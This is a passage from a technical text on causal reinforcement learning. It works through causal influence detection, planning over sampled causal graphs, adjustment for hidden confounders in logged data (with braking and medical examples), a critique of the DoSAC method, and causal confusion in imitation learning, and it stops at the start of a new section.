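A robot's gripper moves a block only while touching it. Because the gripper could touch the block at some point, a single graph for the whole task must include an arrow from the action to the block's position. Luczkow gives an extreme example in which spheres bounce around in a box. Every pair eventually collides, so the graph connects every sphere to every other, although few, if any, affect one another at any given moment. The ball and paddle in the video game Pong also interact only on contact.

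Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the action's influence separately in each state s:

Cⱼ(s) = Eₐ[ KL( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the wet-road calculation above, for example, the influence of braking on stopping is 0.12 bits on wet roads and zero on dry ones, a difference that an average over all states would hide.

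The value depends on how often the policy takes each action, so Seitzer and colleagues calculate it as if the agent chose actions uniformly at random. If hard and soft braking are equally likely, the influence on wet roads rises to 0.19 bits. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero chance is enough to test whether there is any influence.

In practice, a neural network predicts a normal distribution for the block's next position from the state and the action. The algorithm draws random actions, averages their predictions, and measures how far each prediction is from that average. If the gripper is across the table, the predictions are nearly identical. If it is next to the block, they differ, and the measured influence is high even if the gripper moves away, because another action would have moved the block. The measure therefore shows whether the robot could affect the block at that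 moment, not whether a particular action did.

On a simulated pick-and-place task, the measure scored 0.97 at separating states with influence from those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A rule based on recorded contacts scored 0.79, and a method that inferred influence from a network's attention weights scored 0.46. The simulator did not supply the correct answers for this task, so Seitzer and colleagues estimated them from how far the arm could move in one step. The scores therefore partly reflect agreement with that estimate.

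### Planning with many possible graphs

Several graphs may fit the same data about equally well, so a planner that relies on just one may have the wrong one. Murillo-González and colleagues give each possible arrow a probability and let the planner sample graphs. Their model, CADY, starts with a network that uses every input to predict every next value. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. This technique adds up the network's sensitivity to an input as all the inputs move from zero to their actual values. CADY rescales the contributions to probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98. A second network learns to predict the next state while the arrows switch on and off at random with these probabilities, and the planner uses that network to compare sequences of actions.

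These numbers are not true probabilities. Integrated gradients show what a network relies on, which may be only a correlation, and Murillo-González and colleagues describe the model as drawing on causal theory without strictly adhering to it. The rescaling gives the strongest contribution in each comparison, however weak, a probability of 0.98. It also takes cube roots, so a contribution a thousandth as large still gets about 0.1. CADY samples each arrow independently. If exactly one of two sensors is the true cause and each arrow has probability 0.5, about half of the sampled graphs will contain both arrows or neither. CADY also draws a new graph for every prediction, so the graph can change from one step to the next within a single imagined journey.

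On the cart and pole, the estimated probabilities mostly matched the true graph. The exception was the arrow from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity, whose probability was too low, perhaps because the data contained only weak evidence of the effect.

The main comparison was with PETS, an ensemble of dense networks. When one sensor froze partway through a trial, CADY's performance fell by 1.6% less than that of PETS with the cart and pole, and by 6.1% less with a robot arm pushing an object. With noisy sensors, the differences were 1.2% and 13%. In simulated driving with noisy position estimates, a wheeled robot completed 85.7% of its runs on one course with CADY and 55.7% with PETS. On a steeper course, the figures were 27% and 2.8%. The robot also drove outdoors with a model trained only in simulation.

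Some details make the driving results harder to interpret. In a further test with several planner settings, PETS completed the easier course in 45% of runs without noise and 93% with moderate noise, so something other than noise limited its performance. On the steep course, PETS did slightly better than CADY at two of the higher noise levels. CADY's networks are also far smaller, requiring about a twentieth of the computation for the arm and less than 1/250 for the wheeled robot, and size alone can change how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs. The most direct evidence for using many graphs comes from a test that replaced the sampled graphs with one fixed graph, which reduced performance by 3.2% on the cart and pole and 5.8% on the arm.

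### Checking the graph and recognising failures

To check a graph, an engineer can change one variable, hold the others steady, and see whether the effects match the arrows. Suppose a log records the windscreen wipers but not the road surface. A statistical test on that log may produce an arrow from wipers to stopping distance, because the wipers are usually on when rain has made the road wet. The engineer could show that the arrow is false by switching the wipers on in dry weather, braking, and finding that the stopping distance hasn't changed.

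**Missing variables** can also hide a true arrow. Without the road surface, the braking table shows that the car stopped short 80% of the time with hard braking and 85% with soft braking. Hard braking now looks slightly harmful, and the information falls to 0.003 bits. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that braking has no effect on stopping. On an even mix of wet and dry roads, hard braking would stop the car short 87.5% of the time and soft braking 62.5%. A variable may be missing if older observations, such as a wheel slip a minute ago, improve predictions that should need only the current state, or if an action's effect in the log differs from its effect in an experiment.

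When two variables carry the same information, the test may delete both of their arrows, because neither variable adds anything once the other is known. Wang and colleagues mention a robot arm whose state includes both the joint angles and the hand position, which the angles determine. The developer can detect this problem by removing the variables separately and then together, since predictions get worse only when both are gone. The state of the pushing arm in the CADY experiments also included both joint and hand positions.

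**Merged variables** combine things that have different effects. A single "brake condition" score might cover both worn pads and hot ones, but hot brakes recover after a few minutes and worn ones don't. A merged variable can be detected when cases with the same score and action turn out differently depending on what produced the score. Recording the components separately fixes the problem.

**Too little variation in actions** leaves the test with little or nothing to compare. If drivers on wet roads braked hard in 99 cases out of 100, the information there would fall from 0.12 to about 0.008 bits, although the effect of braking would be the same. If they always braked hard, it would be zero. Counting the cases for each action in each kind of state reveals the problem before any test is run. States must vary too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that CDL needs data from a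 wide range of states, and CDL trains a separate policy just to collect that data.

**Camera images** do not directly provide the variables these methods require. Pixels are poor substitutes because the same pixel may show a car in one frame and the road in the next, and neighbouring pixels change together when an object moves. Wang and colleagues suggest first learning a small set of separate variables from the images. The graph's quality depends on these variables, and a simple way to check them is to move one object while keeping everything else fixed. If several of the learned variables change, they do not correspond to separate parts of the scene, and arrows between them have no clear meaning.

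### Choosing what to control and what to observe

A finished graph shows which variables a policy can ignore. In CDL, a variable is controllable if the action affects it, directly or through other variables. The car's speed and gap are controllable. The road surface is action-relevant because it influences the controllable variables, though the car can't change it. A clock on the dashboard is neither, so CDL drops it. This would be a mistake if the reward depended on the clock, for example if the car had to arrive by a certain time.

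Many tasks need only some of the controllable variables. The method in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore also learns which variables affect the reward, and keeps a smaller set for each task. A robot trained to open one door can ignore a second door, but it needs a different set of variables to open the second.

Choosing what to control is less straightforward, because controlling more variables can make the outcome worse. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two controllable variables, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y:

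X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ ⊕ U₂, Y = X₂ ⊕ U₂

U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coin flips, and ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. X₁ could be a computer's advice to a physician, X₂ the treatment and Y recovery. Half of the patients have an unrecorded condition, U₂, which reverses the treatment they need. The physician notices the condition and reverses the advice for these patients. If the computer always advises treatment 1, everyone recovers. If it sets the treatment itself, only half recover, whichever treatment it chooses and however much data it collects, because the treatment no longer depends on the condition the physician notices.

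The graph alone narrows the options. Once the computer sets the treatment, its advice makes no difference, so there is no point in controlling both. Doing nothing can't beat the best fixed advice. This leaves controlling either the advice or the treatment, with four settings to try instead of nine. The graph doesn't show which of the two is better, because that also depends on the equations. If the last equation were Y = X₂ + U₂, setting the treatment to 1 would give an average of 1.5, and any advice would give 1. Bareinboim and colleagues give a general procedure for finding every set of variables that could be the best one to control. In a simulation with three controllable variables, a learner that tried every combination accumulated a regret of 656 over 10,000 rounds, against 359 for one that used only the sets from this procedure.

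The same reasoning applies to what the policy observes. In another of their examples, a policy that observes a context variable and controls both action variables achieves an average reward of at most 0.75. One that uses the context to control only the first, and lets the second respond naturally, achieves 1. Of the 15 possible combinations of controls and observations, only two are worth trying, and each uses the context to control a single variable.

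All these examples depend on hidden confounders. If there are none, a designer who can control all the direct causes of the outcome cannot do better than to control exactly those variables. But CDL and the method of Cai and colleagues both assume that there are no hidden confounders, so their graphs contain no double-headed arrows and cannot show when hidden confounding makes it better to leave a variable alone. The designer has to get those arrows from experts, such as someone who knows that the physician examines the patient, or from experiments whose results differ from the log.

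## Learning from logged data with hidden confounders

A learner that has only a log can't test an effect by acting, so it has to remove the influence of common causes by calculation. How well this works depends on what the log contains. In the following invented log, the road is wet 30% of the time. Human drivers brake hard with probability 0.9 on wet roads and 0.1 on dry ones, and the crash probabilities are:

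| Road | Hard braking | Soft braking |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 20% | 50% |
| Dry | 1% | 5% |

Hard braking is safer on both wet and dry roads. But 16.1% of the hard stops in the log ended in a crash, compared with 7.0% of the soft stops, because 79% of the hard stops happened on wet roads and only 5% of the soft stops did.

### Back-door adjustment

The logged crash rate weights each surface by its share of the hard stops:

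P(crash | hard) = 0.794 × 0.20 + 0.206 × 0.01 = 0.161

Back-door adjustment weights each surface by its share of all stops:

P(crash | do(hard)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067

P(crash | do(soft)) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

Software that relied on the logged rates would always brake softly and crash 18.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the human drivers. Software that always braked hard would crash 6.7% of the time.

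*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a similar example, in which the driver sees ice that the sensor misses. The paper gives two conditions for the adjustment variables. No variable may be an effect of the action, and together the variables must block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action. The road surface meets both conditions. A record of whether the car skidded would fail the first, because braking affects skidding, and adjusting for skidding could hide part of the effect of braking. The log must also include both kinds of braking on both surfaces.

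The adjusted figures apply only where roads are wet 30% of the time. If roads are wet 60% of the time instead, the same calculation gives 12.4% for hard braking and 32% for soft braking. An analyst can make this correction only if the log records whether the road was wet. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses the harder case where the log omits the confounder and the policy will be used in a new domain.

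### Replacing the missing variable with an assumption

Suppose the log doesn't record the road surface and shows only the rates of 16.1% and 7.0%. To calculate the causal figures from these rates, the analyst needs other variables and an assumption about how they relate to the road surface.

A proxy is a recorded variable that the hidden confounder influences. Suppose the wipers are on in 90% of the wet cases and 10% of the dry ones, however the driver brakes. Adjusting for the wipers as if they were the road surface gives crash rates of 11.0% for hard braking and 9.7% for soft. This removes only a little over a third of the bias, so soft braking still looks safer. If the wipers matched the surface 95% of the time, the rates would be 9.2% and 11.9%, correctly ranking hard braking as safer. An analyst who knows the wipers' error rates can recover the correct crash rates, 6.7% and 18.5%. For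 each combination of braking and outcome, the counts with wipers on and off give two equations that can be solved for the unknown wet and dry counts.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* includes an offline experiment in which a physician's prescriptions depend on patients' unrecorded sensitivity to the drug. The learned policy takes a proxy for this sensitivity as an additional input, and the survey concludes that even a noisy proxy, with a noise level of 0.1, is sufficient. However, knowing a patient's approximate sensitivity could improve prescriptions even if the log had no confounding. The gain therefore comes from both removing bias and having extra information, and the policy still needs the proxy once deployed.

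An instrument is a variable that changes the action but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the manufacturer had fitted a random half of the cars with a chime that prompts drivers to brake hard. With the chime, drivers brake hard on every wet road and half of the dry ones. The chime raises the share of hard stops from 34% to 65% and lowers the crash rate from 10.1% to 8.1%. Dividing the fall in the crash rate by the rise in the share of hard stops gives an average reduction in crash risk of 6.5 percentage points for the stops that the chime changed.

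The average benefit over all stops is larger, at 11.8 points, because nine-tenths of the stops that the chime changed were on dry roads, where hard braking helps less. An instrument such as the chime measures the effect only in the cases it influences, and only if it never makes anyone brake more softly. The estimate would also be wrong if the chime made distracted drivers look up, because looking up would prevent some crashes without changing the braking.

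Front-door adjustment uses a variable that lies between the action and the outcome. Suppose the car records the pressure in its brake line, which is high after 90% of hard presses of the pedal and 10% of soft ones. The pressure varies for mechanical reasons unrelated to the road. With crash probabilities that match the first table, the log would show these crash rates:

| Pedal | High pressure | Low pressure |
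|---|---|---|
| Hard | 13.0% | 43.8% |
| Soft | 1.2% | 7.7% |

The analyst first estimates the effect of pressure by averaging over the drivers' choices, which were 34% hard and 66% soft. This gives a crash rate of 5.2% at high pressure and 20.0% at low. The next step is to combine these rates according to how often each press produces each pressure:

P(crash | do(hard)) = 0.9 × 0.052 + 0.1 × 0.200 = 0.067

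For soft braking, the same step gives 0.185. Both figures are correct, although the calculation never used the road surface. But the method requires that the pedal affect crashes only through the pressure, and that no hidden variable affect both the pressure and either the pedal or crashes. Anti-lock brakes would violate the second condition, because they release pressure when the wheels slip, which happens more on wet roads.

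### Bounds and sensitivity models

Without any of these variables, the log still limits the possible answers. Imagine that every car in the log had braked hard. Some of them did, and their outcomes are on record. They contribute P(crash, hard) to the total. The others braked softly, and under hard braking anywhere from none to all of them might have crashed. For any action a and outcome y, then:

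P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a)

For hard braking, P(crash, hard) is 0.055 and P(hard) is 0.34, so the range is 0.055 to 0.715. For soft braking, the range is 0.047 to 0.387. Each range contains its action's true value, but the two overlap, so they don't show which action is safer. Such ranges always overlap, because the lower limit for one action can't exceed the probability of that action, and the upper limit for any other action is at least that large.

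A sensitivity model narrows the ranges by assuming a limit on the strength of the confounding. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) measures this strength by Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden variable changes the probability of an action in a given state. In the braking example, Γ is 9 because drivers brake hard with probability 0.9 on wet roads and 0.1 on dry ones.

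If we reweight the logged hard stops to represent all stops, no weight can be more than Γ times another. The extreme cases give crashes the highest weight and other stops the lowest, or the reverse, so the odds of a crash under do(hard) lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the logged odds. The earlier bounds still apply. If Γ is at most about 1.6, the ranges for hard and soft braking don't overlap, so soft braking, which looks better in the log, must be better. At the true Γ of 9, the range for hard braking is 0.055 to 0.633, and the range for soft braking is no narrower than before. An analyst can therefore use the model to calculate how much hidden confounding would overturn a conclusion, but can't learn from the log how much there is.

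### Confounding over many decisions

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) models sequences of decisions as a confounded Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, a new draw of hidden noise u affects the recorded action, the reward and the next state. A learner that chooses its own actions faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are averaged over u. These probabilities differ from those in the log, as in the earlier shop example.

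A wet road doesn't quite fit this definition, because it is usually still wet a second later. Pace and colleagues use a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as a patient's medical history. A fixed context is closer to the braking problem, where a policy with memory could gradually infer whether the road is wet from how the car responds.

Wang and colleagues combine a confounded log with online learning in an algorithm called deconfounded optimistic value iteration (DOVI). The log contains variables that satisfy the back-door conditions, but the agent can't observe them when it acts. DOVI estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of d features of the state, the action and the adjustment variables. Before each online episode, it works backwards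 from the last step to the first:

1. It fits Q by least squares to both sources of data. Logged cases use their recorded adjustment variables, and online cases use features averaged over those variables.
2. It adds a bonus to Q for actions whose effects remain uncertain given both sources, which encourages the agent to try them.
3. It selects the action with the highest total in each state.

The agent then runs this policy for one episode and adds the results to its data. Wang and colleagues prove that the total regret after T online steps, in episodes of H steps each, is at most proportional to

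Δ × √(d³H³T)

up to logarithmic terms. The factor Δ measures how much the online data add to the log. If the data cover the features evenly, Δ is about √log(1 + K/(n + d)) for K online episodes and n logged ones. With ten features and 100 online episodes, 10,000 logged episodes reduce it from about 1.5 to 0.1.

The guarantee depends on the linear model and on knowing the averaged features or having the information to compute them. A second version, DOVI+, uses front-door adjustment and treats the intermediate variable as an extra step, which doubles the length of each episode. The results for DOVI and DOVI+ are theoretical, and neither was tested in experiments. Wang and colleagues also compare DOVI with an earlier algorithm that makes weaker assumptions, since it needs only bounds on the transitions. However, that algorithm's long-run regret is the same as that of a learner without a log.

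### Planning for the worst case

Li and colleagues extend the bounds to long sequences. Their algorithm, Causal DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that estimates Q with a neural network. It learns a lower bound on Q:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [R(s, a) + γ × average best Q in the next state] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [r_min + γ × best Q in the worst next state]

P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took action a in state s, R(s, a) is the average logged reward, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The first part is the usual DQN calculation and applies when the demonstrator took action a. The second part assumes the worst possible reward and next state when the demonstrator took a different action. In practice, the algorithm samples states at random and uses the one with the lowest estimated value as the worst next state.

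Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. A skilled program demonstrates the game to a learner whose view of the screen leaves out the opponent. The demonstrator aims for the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. Standard DQN learners trained on these demonstrations fail to find an effective policy. Li and colleagues report that Causal DQN consistently outperforms standard DQN on twelve Atari games with this kind of mismatch between what the demonstrator and the learner see.

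The guarantee is only that the policy's true value is no lower than the bound, so the policy may still be poor. In the one-step braking example, with a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the lower bound is −0.715 for hard braking and −0.387 for soft braking. Causal DQN would therefore choose soft braking, the more dangerous action. This is partly because drivers braked softly more often, which leaves fewer cases where the method must assume the worst outcome.

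This preference for common actions helps when the demonstrator plays well, as in Pong. Some of the gain over DQN may therefore come from staying close to a good player rather than from handling the confounding. Comparisons with imitation, and with other methods that favour the demonstrator's usual actions, would help separate the two explanations.

Worst-case assumptions also accumulate over time. Suppose an action always earns a reward of 1, the demonstrator takes it 90% of the time, and the worst next state is worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action's true value is 100, but its lower bound is only 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3.

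### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

Pace and colleagues take a less extreme approach, training several models called compatible worlds, each with a hidden context and trained to reproduce the log. In one world for the braking data, there is no hidden variable and the logged crash rates are causal. In another, the road surface explains the pattern, and the causal rates are 6.7% and 18.5%. Both fit the log perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't rule out either.

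Each world gives an estimate of the current policy's value, and the variance between these estimates is called delphic uncertainty. Pace and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty due to limited data, which shrinks as the log grows, and from randomness in the environment. Their offline algorithm subtracts the delphic uncertainty, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the target for Q.

The first test of the algorithm used a simulation of sepsis treatment in which the log omitted whether patients had diabetes. The uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure and the only treatment whose results depended on diabetes. The algorithm's advantage over the baselines grew as the confounding became stronger.

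The second test used records from more than 33,000 intensive care stays. Pace and colleagues removed variables that clinicians had used, then restored them to estimate how well each policy would have performed. With all 14 variables removed, their delphic method scored 62.2, against 59.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions rare in the log. Copying the clinicians' actions scored 59.6. With none removed, CQL scored 68.2 and the delphic method 67.6, a difference within the margin of error. CQL was also slightly ahead in two of the cases with weak confounding. These results are what we would expect if the penalty addresses confounding, but the scores are estimates and no patients received the recommended treatments. Six clinicians also compared the policies' recommendations on simulated patients without knowing which policy had made them, and Pace and colleagues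 report that the clinicians' judgements supported the method.

However, the penalty doesn't correct the confounded estimate. With the two braking worlds above, the variance is 0.0022 for hard braking and 0.0033 for soft. The logged crash rates differ by 0.09, so λ would have to exceed 84 before the penalty made hard braking look better. The result also depends on which worlds the developer trains. If they all contain the same error, their predictions will match and the penalty will be zero.

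### Using a confounded log before learning online

A log is less risky as a starting point for online learning, because experience can correct its errors. Bareinboim and colleagues call this causal offline-to-online learning. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the log to calculate an upper limit on the value of each state. They assume the best outcome, instead of the worst, whenever the demonstrator took a different action. This limit becomes a potential Φ(s), and the agent trains on a modified reward:

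r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gets extra reward for reaching promising states. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. So a poor potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

The exact calculation works only with discrete actions, because the probability of any single value of a continuous action is zero. Juliani and colleagues therefore average over the actions in the log instead of finding the best one, and look for the best nearby state instead of the best state overall. With these changes, the potential may no longer be an upper limit, but the cancellation still holds, so the approximation affects only the speed of learning.

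In their simulated Hopper task, a one-legged robot must learn to hop without sensing the angle of its thigh joint, which the demonstrator could sense. An agent trained without this reading reached less than half the performance of one that had it. The agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions that rewards a policy for varied actions as well as high returns. Juliani and colleagues report that their shaped rewards consistently outperform both unshaped SAC and shaping methods that ignore confounding. But their model assumes new hidden noise at each step, and a joint angle carries over from one moment to the next, so the task tests the method outside the conditions of its theorem.

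*Turning Sand to Gold* (Fiskus and Shaham, 2025) uses the term "causal bound" in a different sense, for a limit on a learner's prediction error under its current policy, based on data from its earlier policies. The paper reports large improvements for DQN and SAC, but its theorem assumes no hidden confounders.

### DoSAC and the effect of the state on the action

Do-Calculus Soft Actor-Critic (DoSAC) applies back-door adjustment to the policy itself. Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a hidden variable u influences each action and persists from step to step. The previous value of u affected the previous action, which helped to produce the current state. It also affects the current action, both directly and through the current value of u. This gives two back-door paths between the current state and the current action:

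sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ ← uₜ₋₁ → aₜ

sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ ← uₜ₋₁ → uₜ → aₜ

The other methods in this section estimate the effect of an action on its outcome. DoSAC instead estimates the effect of the state on the action, π(a | do(s)), which is the distribution of actions if something outside the system set the state to s. Vo and colleagues adjust for the previous state and action, which block both paths:

π(aₜ | do(sₜ = s)) = average of p(aₜ | s, aₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) over the overall distribution of (aₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

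DoSAC uses two neural networks to do this. The Backdoor Reconstructor generates a possible previous state and action from the current state. The Interventional Actor then uses all three to generate the next action.

To update Q, DoSAC draws a recorded step from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. It uses the two networks to choose an action a' for the next state s', and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

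r + γ[Q(s', a') − α log π(a' | do(s'))]

The first and second terms in the brackets disappear at the end of an episode. The constant α determines how much the agent values varied actions. This is SAC's usual update with the interventional policy in place of the ordinary one. Vo and colleagues prove that updating the policy this way never lowers their objective for a fixed Q. Their second lemma states that without hidden confounders, DoSAC's objective reduces exactly to SAC's.

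The experiments used four simulated tasks, three with walking robots (Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d) and one with a spacecraft landing. To create confounding, Vo and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to the agent's actions. The standard deviation was 1 for the robots and 0.2 for the lander. The table shows the average return over five training runs, with SAC first and DoSAC second.

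| Training | Testing | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | Without noise | 1,553 / 2,252 | 1,079 / 2,361 | 652 / 3,984 | 271 / 282 |
| With noise | With noise | 39 / 45 | 421 / 525 | 31 / 821 | 271 / 283 |
| Without noise | Without noise | 496 / 3,502 | 2,285 / 3,630 | 944 / 2,272 | 273 / 274 |
| Without noise | With noise | −47 / −67 | 301 / 302 | 87 / 221 | 270 / 271 |

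Many of these differences are too large to attribute to chance. On Humanoid, DoSAC outscored SAC by almost 1,300 when both were trained with noise and tested without it, and the standard errors were 127 for DoSAC and 73 for SAC. DoSAC also scored higher than the other five algorithms tested under those conditions, although ACE, another causality-inspired method, came fairly close on Walker2d with 3,573.

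### Whether the adjustment explains DoSAC's gains

Vo and colleagues attribute the gains to removing confounding. Their equations and results give several reasons to doubt this, which they do not discuss.

The sampling procedure doesn't appear to perform the adjustment. The back-door formula requires previous states and actions from their overall distribution, regardless of the current state. DoSAC's algorithm instead generates them from the current state s and then chooses an action given both. If the two networks fit the recorded data, the law of total probability gives

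Σ p(a | s, past) × p(past | s) = p(a | s)

This is the ordinary policy that the adjustment was meant to replace. In the braking example, the equivalent mistake would be to weight wet roads by 0.794, their share of the hard stops, instead of 0.3. That would give the unadjusted 16.1%. Vo and colleagues correctly write the overall distribution as an average over states from the replay buffer, but they then mistakenly set the buffer state equal to the current one. Training also pushes the networks towards high returns, so they may not fit the data, but a poor fit wouldn't produce the right weights either.

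The experiments also seem to lack the confounder shown in the causal graph. As described, the noise makes control harder, but it is drawn independently at each step and added after the agent chooses its action. Past noise can affect the next choice only by changing the state, which the agent observes. The noise is therefore not a common cause of the state and the agent's choice, and neither back-door path exists. Schulte and Poupart's argument about online learning also applies, because the agent's choices depend only on inputs it can access.

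The results without noise are even harder to reconcile with the causal explanation. The second lemma implies that DoSAC and SAC have the same objective without noise, yet DoSAC scored 3,630 to SAC's 2,285 on Humanoid, and 3,502 to 496 on Ant. On Ant, DoSAC's relative advantage was much larger without noise than with it. The pattern was the opposite on Humanoid and Walker2d, so the noise may matter in some way. But when agents were trained without noise and tested with it, DoSAC had almost no advantage on Humanoid and did slightly worse than SAC on Ant.

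DoSAC's more flexible policy could explain much of this. SAC normally chooses each action from a single bell-shaped distribution. DoSAC first generates a random past and then chooses an action that depends on it, so its overall distribution can have several peaks. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy with two peaks can try both routes. A single bell curve centred between the two routes would often send the robot into the obstacle.

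DoSAC may also explore more than SAC. Vo and colleagues approximate the update by calculating the reward for varied actions from the action's probability given one generated past. This omits the variety added by generating different pasts, so the same α can allow more randomness.

Two modified versions of DoSAC would help distinguish these explanations. One would generate the past from a randomly chosen state in the replay buffer, as the adjustment formula requires. The other would replace the generated past with random numbers, which would keep the flexible policy but remove its causal interpretation. The tests should also use noise that persists between steps, like a gust of wind, so that there is a confounder for the method to remove.

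## Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation, then executes the actions the network predicts.

A policy learned from demonstrations can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. If the developer covers the dashboard and trains the same network on the same drives, it learns to brake for pedestrians instead. The first network's reliance on the light is an example of causal confusion.

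### Why held-out accuracy hides the fault

Suppose that in 1,000 frames, recorded at ten frames a second, the driver brakes for five pedestrians, for 20 frames each time. The light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. It makes ten errors, so it is 99% accurate. Under another rule, the car brakes for pedestrians but starts and stops braking 0.3 seconds late. This rule makes 30 errors, so it is 97% accurate.

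Developers usually test a network on demonstrations they held back from training. In those drives the human still operates the brake and the light still comes on in response, so the light rule scores about 99% again. On the road, the software operates the brake. The light is off at the start, so the software never brakes and the light never comes on. The car hits all five pedestrians. If something else applied the brake for a moment, the light would come on and the software would never release the brake. The rule that scored lower in the test would brake for every pedestrian, though slightly late.

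Extra inputs can therefore make a policy worse. A network that sees both the light and the road could use the road to decide when to start braking, but doing so improves its predictions on only five frames in 1,000. More demonstrations help slowly because they contain the same small share of these frames.

De Haan and colleagues found this pattern when they added the expert's previous action to the observations in standard control tasks. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who compared networks driving in a realistic video game with and without access to the car's past positions. The network with this history had the better validation score, a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, it covered a distance of 145 and averaged 6.5 collisions,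 against 269 and 3.4 for the network without it. These results fit the same pattern, although the collision counts varied widely and the experiment didn't test which feature caused the worse driving.

### Searching for the expert's reasons

The conditional mutual information test for finding arrows doesn't work well here. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The observations were two real causes of the expert's action and one nuisance variable, the previous action. Given the previous state and action, the two causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the nuisance variable carried 0.027. The previous state and action almost completely determine the current state, so the current state adds little information even when the expert is reacting to it, which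 violates the faithfulness assumption.

De Haan and colleagues therefore use new experience to choose between graphs. Each of n features either has an arrow to the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs. Their method has four steps:

1. **Train one network for all the graphs.** For each training example, pick a graph at random and set the features it leaves out to zero. Give the network the remaining features and a list of which ones they are, and train it to predict the expert's action.
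2. **Try a graph.** Run the network with one graph's features for a whole episode and record the total reward.
3. **Update the weights.** Use linear regression on all the episodes so far to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. Choose later graphs according to these weights.
4. **Select the final graph.** After a set number of episodes, keep the features with positive weights.

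In the braking example, suppose an episode scores 1 if the car stops for the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The car stops only if the network's input includes the pedestrian and excludes the light. If the algorithm tries all four combinations equally often, the pedestrian gets a weight of +0.5 and the light gets −0.5, so the final policy uses the pedestrian alone. With 30 features there are over a billion possible graphs, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant. However, it assumes that the features' contributions add up, so it could miss two features that help only in combination.

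A second version queries the expert instead of using rewards. It runs the policies to collect situations, selects those where the policies disagree most, and has the expert choose an action for each. A frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off would be a good choice. De Haan and colleagues suggest the reward version when it is unacceptable to put a human driver in danger. But in that version the car drives with policies that ignore pedestrians, so for this task it should be run in a simulator.

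The tests covered MountainCar, the Hopper robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a number on the screen showed the previous action, and a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 features. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version found the correct causes and came close to the performance of cloning without the nuisance variable. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched that performance. Querying the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

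The same network with every feature switched on performed significantly worse on MountainCar and Hopper, so the gain came from selecting features and not just from the unusual training. Another baseline, DAgger, repeatedly queries the expert about situations that the imitator gets into. It needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The comparison with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gives less support to the causal explanation. GAIL uses no causal graph and trains the imitator in the environment to behave like the expert. On Hopper, its learning curves with and without the nuisance variable did not differ significantly, and it matched the causal method after about 1,500 episodes. Practice in the environment was therefore enough to avoid the confusion on that task, and the search over graphs mainly reduced the practice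 needed. On the Atari games, however, GAIL never did better than chance.

The method also depends on having separate features. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar variables with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used practice episodes and from −140 to −165 when it used expert questions. They tested their solution only in simulations with an artificial nuisance variable. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) confirmed that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving, and Wen and colleagues (2020) studied a version in which imitators that see past observations copy the expert's previous action.

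### When the expert sees more than the imitator

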